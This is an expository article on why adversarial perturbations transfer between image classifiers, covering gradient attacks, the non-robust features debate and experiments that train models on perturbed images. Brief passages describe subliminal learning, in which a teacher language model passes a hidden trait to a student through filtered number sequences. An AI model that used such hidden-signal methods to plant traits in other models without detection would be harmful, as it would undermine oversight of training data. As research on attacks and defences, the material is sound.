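# Adversarial example transfer as a guide to which hidden training signals carry between models

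## Signals hidden in data and two ways they can transfer

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. To a person, the altered image looks the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an adversarial example made using one neural network often fools others, even ones with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can develop an attack on their own model and then use it against a system whose workings they have never inspected.

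The small change that turns a photograph into an adversarial example is a signal that a model responds to and a person cannot read. Tiny synthetic training sets and text written by a language model with an unusual trait can also carry such signals. Some work on many models, while others work only on the model they came from. The source model is the model used to make the signal. A receiving model is any other model that gets the signal, as an input or as training data.

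### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, including "frog" and "truck"; ImageNet, a much larger collection, has 1,000. A neural-network classifier computes the label using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network's architecture specifies how many layers it has and how they connect. Its initialization is the set of weights it has before a given round of training. For a network trained from scratch, these weights are random. For a language model about to be fine-tuned (trained further), they are the product of its earlier training, so two language models with the same initialization may share far more than a random seed.

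The loss is a single number that measures how wrong an answer is. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight or pixel value increases. Training computes the gradient for the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attack on a finished classifier keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

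### Building a perturbation step by step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Given an image x with true label y, the attack runs as follows.

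1. Start from a random point within the size limit around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Put any value that has strayed past the limit back at the limit. This is the projection, written Π. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, each round replaces the current image x_t with

x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ]

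For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 and can change each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 8/255, or about 0.03.

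A limit like this, which caps the change to each value separately, is called an L-infinity limit. An L2 limit caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 rules out that change, but it allows a single value to change by half its range if no other value changes. Under an L2 limit, each step of the attack follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, rather than the gradient's signs. If the perturbation becomes too long, the projection scales all of it down to the limit.

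Changes this small can affect a model's output because their effects add up across many input values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If n values each move by ε in the harmful direction, and the average weight has size m, the sum moves by ε·m·n. With 3,072 values and ε at 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically moving the sum by less than twice the average weight if the weights are all of similar size.

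### Three kinds of hidden signal

An adversarial perturbation is the difference between the original image and the altered one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one chosen wrong label. For a targeted attack, projected gradient descent lowers the loss on the target label instead of raising the loss on the true one. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known picture in the field, which shows a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change of about one brightness level per pixel.

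Distilled images are a few synthetic images that replace a full dataset for training. Dataset distillation optimises their pixels through a network until a classifier trained on them does well on real photographs. Unlike an adversarial attack, it does not limit the size of the pixel changes, so the images need not resemble any photograph.

The remaining signal is in ordinary-looking output from a language model. Cloud and colleagues devised the experiment, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model, the source, to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except such numbers and their separators. The experimenters then fine-tune a "student" model, the receiver, on the remaining replies, without ever giving it the instruction.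 When asked for its favourite animal, the student in some settings says "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning, even though nobody optimised the numbers to carry the trait. This effect is called subliminal learning.

### How researchers found that perturbations transfer

Szegedy and colleagues expected the exact shape of a perturbation to be an accident of one training run. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network with the same layer sizes as the first on the other half. Then they searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled the first network on every image. Of these, 26.2% also fooled the network with different layer sizes, and 5.9% fooled the network trained on different data. Random noise of the same size gave error rates between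 2.2% and 2.6%, barely above the networks' ordinary error of about 2%, so the 5.9% reflects a real but small effect. When they enlarged the perturbations by about two thirds, from 0.06 to 0.1 in average size, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still produced errors under 3%. The smallest perturbation that fools a model only just crosses that model's boundary between two labels, so it is not surprising that it often falls short of another model's boundary.

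Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that if networks behave much like linear models, a perturbation's effect depends mainly on its direction, and models trained for the same task will learn similar weights and therefore be vulnerable to similar directions. Models fooled by the same example should then tend to make the same mistake. The researchers perturbed images of digits using a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if the choice among the nine wrong digits were random. A much less linear classifier agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. The linear hypothesis predicts this result less well, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves some shared mistakes unexplained.

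Two years later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that the effect extends well beyond neural networks. They compared five types of classifier on MNIST. Between neural networks trained on separate batches of 10,000 digits, at least 49% of perturbed images transferred. Transfer across types was uneven. Decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images made for other types of model, while neural networks misclassified only between 0.82% and 38.27%. The perturbations were large by later standards, with a limit of 0.25 or 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for the neural networks. The researchers also attacked commercial services. They used 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon to train a substitute, and the Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the images they perturbed with it.

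This left open whether a chosen mistake would transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this on five ImageNet classifiers with 100 photographs. Untargeted perturbations made using one classifier fooled another in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted perturbations aimed for a specific label far in meaning from the true one. The source model gave that label every time, but the other models gave it in 0% to 4% of cases. Larger perturbations did not help. When one perturbation was optimised against four classifiers at once, the fifth, which was left out, gave the target label for 11% to 46% of the images.

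That result is compatible with the 84.6% agreement on MNIST, although the two seem at odds. An untargeted perturbation pushes an image towards whichever wrong label is nearest, and models may well agree on which label that is. Liu and colleagues saw a hint of this in one photograph of an anemone fish, for which three related networks all switched first to "orange". A perturbation aimed at a distant label out of 1,000 needs much more agreement between models to transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put the range of transfer rates at a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset.

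### Prediction transfer and training transfer

All of these rates come from giving a perturbed image to a finished model and recording its answer. They therefore measure prediction transfer, in which an already trained receiving model responds to the signal as the source model does. In training transfer, the receiving model trains on data that contain the signal, and the test is whether it acquires the behaviour that the signal encodes. Papernot and colleagues already drew a similar distinction in a footnote, separating the transfer of adversarial examples from "knowledge transfer", which means transferring what one model has learned to another model.

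The two kinds of transfer can differ greatly for targeted perturbations. On ImageNet, these perturbations almost never made another trained model give the target label. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained new classifiers on perturbed images. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 photograph towards a randomly chosen class and labelled it as that class, so a dog might be labelled "truck". Classifiers trained only on these images correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

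The two results come from different datasets and attacks, so they don't show the same perturbation failing one test and passing the other. But there is good reason to expect such cases. In prediction transfer, each perturbation has to outweigh all the evidence of a dog in the photograph by itself, whereas in training transfer it only needs to have a consistent bias across thousands of images. This is because training adds up slight regularities.

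Conversely, a signal that finished models respond to strongly may not carry over to a model trained on it, depending on the labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean digits and perturbed digits with their true labels, a method called adversarial training. Perturbed images had fooled an ordinary network of this kind 89.4% of the time, but images made using that ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one only 19.6% of the time. Training with the true labels had taught the new network to disregard the perturbations.

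### What to compare a transfer rate with

A receiving model also misclassifies some unperturbed images, and these errors can be mistaken for transfer unless researchers exclude them. Liu and colleagues did so by using only photographs that all five classifiers got right. Papernot and colleagues define transfer as a change in the receiving model's answer, which would also exclude these errors, but they report plain error rates on perturbed images, which include digits the receiving model would have got wrong anyway. Testing random noise of the same size is also useful, because it shows whether the errors depend on the perturbation's direction or whether any perturbation of that size would cause them.

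For a targeted attack, the rate at which the receiving model gives the target label when noise is added to the same images instead of the perturbation is a safer baseline than one divided by the number of classes. In the ImageNet experiment, the noise rate was 0%. The class-count baseline, 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet, can mislead because a network may give some labels much more often than others. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed pure noise to a CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% of its confident answers were "frog" and none were "airplane". A perturbation aimed at "frog" could seem to transfer very well to such a network even if it had no more effect than noise.

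Measuring training transfer requires a control model, trained in the same way on data without the signal. For the mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, the control is trained on the same photographs and random labels without the perturbations, and should do about as well as guessing. For distilled images, a fair control is trained on an equal number of ordinary photographs. The control matters even more for language models because they already have preferences. One model that Nief and colleagues tested named the wolf 8.9% of the time before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on numbers may shift such a figure by itself. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) therefore also generated number sequences with the original model, which lacked the trait. They trained control students on those sequences with identical settings and counted only the gap between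 the two groups of students as transfer.

### What makes a hidden signal portable

A signal is portable if it shows training transfer to models with a different initialization or architecture. Most signals probably mix a portable part with a model-specific part, which affects only the source model because it depends on that model's starting weights, design or training sample. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the portable part of adversarial perturbations to the data. In their account, models trained separately on similar images learn some of the same brittle but useful patterns, called non-robust features, and shared starting weights play no role. Shared starting weights may be essential for subliminal learning, however. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must begin from the same weights, whereas Tang and colleagues measured transfer between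 models that did not, though it was usually much weaker. This leaves open what two models must have in common for a signal made through one to train the other.

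## What it means for models to share a brittle feature

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation depends on what counts as a feature. In ordinary use, the word could mean anything from a dog's ear to the brightness of one pixel, so they define mathematically what a feature is and what makes one useful or brittle.

### Useful features and brittle ones

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a single number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, which puts all features on the same scale.

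A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the images and labels that the task produces. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature's sign matches the label. If the two classes are equally common, the average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label, so 0 means the feature doesn't help predict the label and 1 means it predicts the label perfectly.

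A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as all those below some L2 length, and "inf" picks the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the robust condition for every γ of zero or more, so the worst allowed perturbation makes its average correlation with the label negative. For tasks with more classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives an equivalent test, in which a feature is robust if it still correlates with its own class after the perturbation and non-robust if it correlates with some other class.

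A feature can be both reliable and brittle, as a comparison of two invented features shows. The wide feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The narrow feature averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. After scaling, the wide feature has a usefulness of 0.71 and the narrow one 0.93. A classifier that used only the wide feature would misclassify 16% of images, compared with 0.6% for the narrow one. If an attacker can shift either feature by 0.1 before scaling, the wide feature's usefulness falls slightly, to 0.64, while the narrow feature's falls to −0.93.

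Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two classes with Gaussian distributions. The attacker measures a change by its L2 length, but the change's effect on the classifier depends on its size relative to the data's usual variation in that direction. Models are vulnerable where these two measures differ. For a fixed total variation, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

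A classifier in this framework adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w_f, and answers with the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

In a neural network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and b is a constant. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using whatever features correlate with the label, robust or not, so it doesn't exclude the narrow feature.

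Usefulness is an average over images, so a feature that is useful overall can still point to the wrong label for some of them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unperturbed test images on which adversarially trained models outperform standard ones, which suggests that brittle features mislead the standard models on those images. Usefulness also depends on the dataset, so *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) measures it separately for each distribution of images.

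### From shared features to transfer

The definitions alone don't imply that anything transfers. The argument for transfer needs three further premises.

1. Models trained on the same kind of data learn overlapping sets of non-robust features.
2. A perturbation that follows a model's gradient moves the non-robust features which that model uses.
3. A new model trained on data in which only those features predict the label will learn to use them.

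Premises 1 and 2 explain prediction transfer, because the perturbation changes a feature that the receiving model also relies on. Premises 2 and 3 explain training transfer, where the receiving model need not have learned the feature already and only has to be capable of learning it.

Separate samples of the same kind of image contain the same useful features, so models that learn whatever is useful are likely to find them. Ilyas and colleagues say only that this is likely, and the models' training objective seems to matter as well as their data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image collection, that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a classifier trained on labels. They trained several kinds of model on these versions and compared each one's accuracy with that of the same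 kind of model trained on the original images. On the non-robust version, a model trained on labels kept 64.5% of that accuracy. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and never sees a label, kept 14.1%, as measured by fitting a simple classifier to its internal activity. On the robust version, the model trained on labels kept 88.0% and the diffusion model kept 86.1%. Li and colleagues propose rating a feature by its worst result across learning methods, and most of these brittle features would then not count as useful. Premise 1 is therefore much safer for two models trained on labels than for two models that share only their images.

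The claim that gradients move class features has some mathematical support. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse a network with one hidden layer whose training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost no pattern in common. If ε is the size limit and t is the target label, the perturbation is

η = ε · t · Σ λ_k y_k x_k / ‖ Σ λ_k y_k x_k ‖

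The sum runs over all the training images x_k, each with its label y_k and a positive weight λ_k. So a perturbation that looks like noise is a blend of the whole training set, with the images of one class added and those of the other subtracted. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same researchers drop the condition on the images and prove a similar result for any data, with an extra remainder term. Their proof requires a very wide network, whose width grows with the square of the number of pixels, although about 100 hidden units were enough in their experiments on Gaussian data.

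Neither proof shows that every successful perturbation changes shared features. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes of adversarial examples, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one model but hardly any others. Premise 2 is about ordinary gradient attacks that are not designed to avoid shared features.

Premise 3 depends on how slight regularities add up in training. In the one-hidden-layer analysis, the new model's decision is the sum of a term from the mislabelled images and a term from the perturbations. If the labels are random, the images' contributions partly cancel, while the perturbations all point along the same line and reinforce each other. For a test image that resembles every training image slightly but none closely, the perturbation term outgrows the image term by a factor of about √N, where N is the number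 of training images. If a test image closely resembles a few training images, their wrong labels can decide the answer instead.

The wide-network proof also assumes that the two models are initialized independently, so it does not rely on shared starting weights. It shows that the new model gives the same answer as the source model, whether or not that answer is correct, for inputs far enough from the decision boundaries and subject to a condition on how the boundaries line up. On real images, the new classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on mislabelled photographs did well on the true task, although *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) traces part of that success to faint robust features in the perturbations.

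### Whether the definition rules anything out

Nakkiran considers the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous" because, he argues, every data distribution has such features, and every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data. One way to build a twin of a robust feature f is to define a function that equals f on every image the data can contain and −f on every other input. The two are equally useful on real images. But if some tiny perturbation always leads from a real image to an input that the data never contain, an attacker can reverse the twin's sign. The same construction works for any dataset of this kind, so we learn nothing about such a dataset from the fact that it has useful non-robust features.

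Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) discuss Nakkiran's experiments at length in *Discussion and Author Responses* but do not directly answer this charge. They come closest when they list claims they did not intend to make, one of which is that adversarial examples result purely from the dataset. They write that a dataset may admit a brittle, useful function that no model learns, or that only certain architectures can learn.

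That concession greatly weakens the objection. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the artificial twin, so the twin does not undermine the claim that trained models share brittle features. But a brittle feature in the data no longer explains transfer by itself. The theory also needs premise 1, a claim about which functions networks tend to learn, and that premise needs evidence from actual models.

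Later researchers have narrowed the definition in this direction. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in a network's penultimate layer as features, which excludes any function that no unit computes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues look for features that separately trained models respond to. They train four more copies of the attacked model from different random seeds and average their outputs. They then measure how far a perturbation shifts this average and divide that shift by the typical difference between real images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the perturbation shifted the average about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploited a blind spot in the attacked model, which Crawford and colleagues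 call an adversarial bug.

This test is feasible, unlike a search through all possible functions, but it risks being circular. If we define a shared feature as whatever makes other models respond to a perturbation, we can't also use shared features to explain why they respond. The explanation needs separate evidence of the feature that does not depend on prediction transfer. Crawford and colleagues propose two signs that perturbations exploit real features: they should teach a new model the task, and they should survive the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the model's training. In their experiment, ordinary adversarial images kept the target label 95.1% of the time after such changes, compared with 3.9% for images designed not to transfer. They add that the method assumes models trained from different seeds end up with similar decision boundaries, which may not hold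 where results vary a lot between training runs.

### A robust feature contaminated by a brittle one

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, accepts the formulas and asks what kinds of feature satisfy them. He looks at weighted sums of pixels. If a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, then under an L2 limit of ε

robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / s

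The last term is how far an attacker can push the feature. It is large when the weights are large compared with the variation they pick up in real images. Goh applied this to frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, using the main directions of variation in the images as the features. The features that captured fine detail were both less useful and less robust than the others, and none stood out as useful but brittle.

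He could still construct such features by adding up many brittle directions that are each nearly useless but together predict the label. He considers this method closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. His other method blends a robust, useful direction with a brittle, useless one. The robust part makes the blend predict the label and the brittle part lets an attacker reverse it, so the blend meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature even though the data contain no brittle pattern that predicts anything. If a classifier relied on blends like this, its adversarial perturbations might carry no information about the task.

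Engstrom and colleagues grant that their definition allows this, but argue that one of their experiments rules it out as the explanation of their results. They perturbed every image of a class towards the next class in the list and gave it the next class's label. If the classifier had used blended features, the perturbation would have reversed only the useless part and left the robust part attached to the wrong label. A new model would have learned this wrong association and failed on real images. The new models performed well above chance, so at least some of the reversed patterns must have been predictive on their own.

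This is a good answer to the claim that the features are only contamination, but it doesn't establish that robust and brittle features are separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that both rest on the same underlying patterns. Its evidence is that a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. Goh leaves open the problem of defining useful brittle features in a way that separates them from contaminated ones.

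### Two classifiers, one task

An invented task, simple enough to solve by hand, shows how a perturbation can combine what two models share with what only one has. Each image has 10,000 pixels, which average +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. Each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is much larger than the difference between the classes, so a model can detect that difference only by adding up many pixels. A classifier given this pattern and weighting all pixels equally would misclassify 2.3% of images.

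Models A and B each estimate the pattern from their own 2,500 labelled images, by reversing the sign of the images in the −1 class and then averaging all of them. The resulting 10,000 pixel averages are the model's weights. Each weight is the true value, 0.02, plus a sampling error that is typically also about 0.02. Over all the pixels, the true pattern and the sampling error each have an L2 length of 2. A and B share the true pattern, but their sampling errors are unrelated, so the cosine between their weights is 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Each model misclassifies about 8% of new images.

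An attacker now perturbs images along A's weights, away from the true class, with an L2 size of 2. That is about 0.02 per pixel, a fiftieth of the noise. Before the attack, A's score was on average 1.41 standard deviations on the correct side of its boundary. The attack moves it by 2 standard deviations, which raises A's error to about 72%. The cosine between the two models' weights is 0.5, so B's score moves by only 1 standard deviation, and B's error rises to about 34%. A perturbation of the same size in a random direction would leave both models' error at about 8%.

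For training transfer, the experimenter takes 2,500 new images, gives each a random label, and perturbs it along A's weights towards that label. A student then averages these images the same way A and B did. Because the random labels match the true classes only about half the time, the class patterns in the original images cancel out, but the perturbations do not. The student classifies about 84% of unperturbed images correctly. A control student trained on the same images and labels without the perturbations gets about 50%.

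By Goh's formula, A's score has a usefulness of 0.82, which the attack reduces to −0.34. With a slightly lower limit of 1.5, A shows the contamination Goh described. The true pattern alone keeps a positive robust usefulness of 0.22 and the sampling error is useless on new images, but A's blend of the two falls to −0.05. The example also fails the stricter experiment that Engstrom and colleagues cite in their defence. If the experimenter perturbed every image towards the opposite class and labelled it as that class, the student would get only about 32% right, because the true pattern left in each image, now with the wrong label, would outweigh the correct signal in the perturbation. The real classifiers passed that test, so their brittle features must reverse more completely than the pattern in this example.

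There are other reasons not to read the percentages as predictions about real networks. Models that only average images can't differ in initialization or architecture, so all of A's peculiarities come from its sample. If each model had 10,000 training images instead of 2,500, the cosine would rise to 0.8, and the same attack would give error rates of 58% for A and 43% for B. Deep networks can also differ for reasons that more data may not remove. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) warns against such extrapolation because a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can still reach perfect accuracy on unperturbed Gaussian data, which does not happen on CIFAR-10.

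### Passing on the task and passing on a quirk

A's weights are the sum of the true pattern and a sampling error, so the attacker could perturb images along either one alone. The table gives approximate results for perturbations of size 2. The students train as before, on 2,500 images with random labels.

| Direction of the perturbation | A's error | B's error | Student's accuracy on the task | Cosine between student and A |
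|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 8% | 8% | 50% | 0 |
| All of A's weights | 72% | 34% | 84% | 0.71 |
| True pattern only | 50% | 50% | 92% | 0.5 |
| A's sampling error only | 50% | 8% | 50% | 0.5 |

Perturbations based on the true pattern and on the sampling error are equally effective against A, so measurements on A alone could not tell them apart. Testing them on B does, because B misclassifies half the inputs perturbed with the true pattern and is unaffected by the sampling error. This is the strongest case for treating prediction transfer as evidence of shared features.

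A student trained on the sampling error performs at chance on the real task, but it has learned something from A. Its weights are no closer to A's than B's are. On images of pure noise, it agrees with A two thirds of the time, whereas an unrelated model would agree half the time. If an attacker perturbs an image along A's sampling error towards a chosen label, the student gives that label about 92% of the time. The student has acquired a weakness of A's that B does not have, even though it shared no starting weights with A.

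Engstrom and colleagues describe the same situation in general terms. A classifier may put a large weight on a feature that doesn't help with natural images. A new model trained on perturbations of that feature would also learn to depend on it, and so would fail on real data. Because their own new models succeeded, they conclude that their perturbations must contain more than such quirks. This reasoning is sound about task performance, but failure on the task would not have shown that nothing had passed between the models.

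Training transfer therefore has to be measured for a particular behaviour. For adversarial perturbations, that is usually the ability to classify real images, and a quirk of the source model counts as noise. For a signal meant to pass on a quirk, such as a teacher model's odd preference, the quirk is the behaviour to measure, and accuracy on a shared task doesn't matter. The student in the last row of the table learned nothing from A as measured by the task, but its weights came as close to A's as those of the student that reached 92%.

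## Training a new model on adversarial perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on adversarially perturbed images to find out whether the patterns an attack changes are useful in themselves. If perturbations towards "truck" contain part of what distinguishes trucks, training on them should help the network recognise real ones. The network would learn nothing about the real classes if the perturbations worked only because of a quirk in the source model.

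### Building the two mislabelled datasets

To build both datasets, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a source model, a 50-layer network called ResNet-50, on ordinary images with their true labels. They then processed every training image x in three steps.

1. Choose a target label t.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a nearby image x_adv that the source model classifies as t.
3. Save x_adv with the label t, and discard the true label.

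In symbols, step 2 looks for

x_adv = argmin L(x′, t), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where "argmin" means the image with the lowest loss. For CIFAR-10, ε was an L2 limit of 0.5, and the attack took 100 steps of length 0.1. A new classifier, the student, then trained from scratch on the saved images alone. The test used unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The datasets differ only in step 1. In the random dataset, t is equally likely to be any class, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its true label. In the permuted dataset, t is always the class after the true one in the list. Every bird is labeled "cat", every deer is labeled "dog", and the last class takes the label of the first.

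The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The L2 limit for this dataset was 3. The table gives the students' accuracy on real test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
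| Perturbed images, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so both students learned a great deal about the real classes. They also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set with somewhat different images. The results therefore probably don't depend on peculiarities of the usual test images.

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the nine groups are very unequal in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if the test images keep those proportions. The students probably did not score well by always answering "dog", since neither labelling scheme favours it. But a student that classified dogs well and most other animals badly could reach 64.4%. The CIFAR-10 results are safer evidence because the ten classes are equal in size.

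### Why permuted labels make a stricter test

Random labels remove any connection between the visible object and the label, but the attack can restore a weak one. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who can move it by only 0.1 cannot reverse its sign, so it is robust. With random labels, its average product with the label is zero. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned label in every image, which raises the average to 0.1. Over 50,000 images, chance would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.004, so a student could easily detect the difference. It would then learn to tell cats from dogs through a robust feature, which is not what the experiment is meant to show.

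Permuted labels prevent this. If every dog has the label "cat", the attack raises the feature from −1 to −0.9, which is still far on the dog side. The feature's average product with the assigned label is about −0.9, and a student that relies on it will classify real dogs as cats. Robust features therefore lower the student's accuracy on true labels, so any accuracy it achieves must come from other patterns.

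Goh measured how much robust information leaks into each dataset. He took ten weighted sums of pixels from a linear classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. He could calculate exactly how far a perturbation can move a weighted sum, so he could certify that these features were robust to L2 changes of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on these ten features alone. It classified 23.5% of real test images correctly when trained on the random dataset and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the permuted dataset.

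Goh concludes that robust features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy on the random dataset. But the 88% seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result, and his own test used CIFAR-10, where the student scored 63.3%. If we subtract the 10% that guessing would give from both 23.5 and 63.3, leaked features could explain 13.5 of the remaining 53.3 points, or about a quarter. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. However, he certified the features only up to half the size of the perturbations in the dataset, and some of them may not count as robust at the full size. He accepts that most of the accuracy on the permuted dataset plausibly comes from non-robust features.

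To check what the permuted student had learned, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against shifted labels, so that "cat" counted as the right answer for a bird. The student gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. It had relied more on the patterns in the perturbations than on the visible objects, although both predicted its training labels.

When they made the permuted dataset with an adversarially trained source model instead, the result reversed, and the student gave the true label for only 5.8% of images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change such a source model's answer, so they added little that the student could learn instead of the visible objects. The random version of this dataset still produced 25.2% accuracy. Some of that is probably leakage, because an attack on a model that relies on robust features will mostly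 change robust features.

### How far the result depends on the attack

The permuted result varies a lot between set-ups. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with standard attacks, his student models scored 33.2% under an L2 limit of 2.5 and 23.7% under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Kumano and colleagues tested more cases, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. When they assigned random labels to photographs and digits, they chose only from the nine wrong classes, so every label was false. They also tried attacks that change only a few pixels, and perturbations placed on random noise instead of real images.

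| Perturbation and labels | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| L2, permuted | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| L-infinity, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| L-infinity, permuted | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Few pixels, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Few pixels, permuted | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |
| L2 on noise images, random | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

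Learning from perturbations clearly happens in more than one laboratory's network. The permuted scores are much less stable. On CIFAR-10 they range from 16.8% when only a few pixels are changed to 51.5% for L-infinity changes, and Nakkiran's own L-infinity test gave only 23.7%. The scores depend on how much the student relies on the perturbation rather than the visible object, and this balance can shift either way with the network and attack settings. On MNIST, with only a few pixels changed, the score was 0.71%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the student had learned the visible digits very well under the wrong labels.

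A high permuted score is therefore strong evidence that the perturbations contain useful brittle features. A low score is only weak evidence that they don't, since the student may have failed to learn useful patterns because others were easier to learn. The random dataset is better for detecting a faint signal, although that signal may come partly from robust features.

### Five architectures under both kinds of transfer

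If shared features explain both kinds of transfer, a model that learns more from a source's perturbations should also be easier to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. For each, they trained one network on the permuted dataset made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on real images. They trained another on ordinary images and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Architectures with higher accuracy were also fooled more often.

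This experiment links the two kinds of transfer directly, but it compares only five networks. A correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The networks also differ in many ways besides the brittle features they tend to learn. One architecture may learn faint patterns of all kinds more easily. It would then learn more from the perturbed images, and its ordinarily trained version might use more brittle features and be easier to fool through any source model. Both measures would rise together even if the architecture were not especially similar to the ResNet-50.

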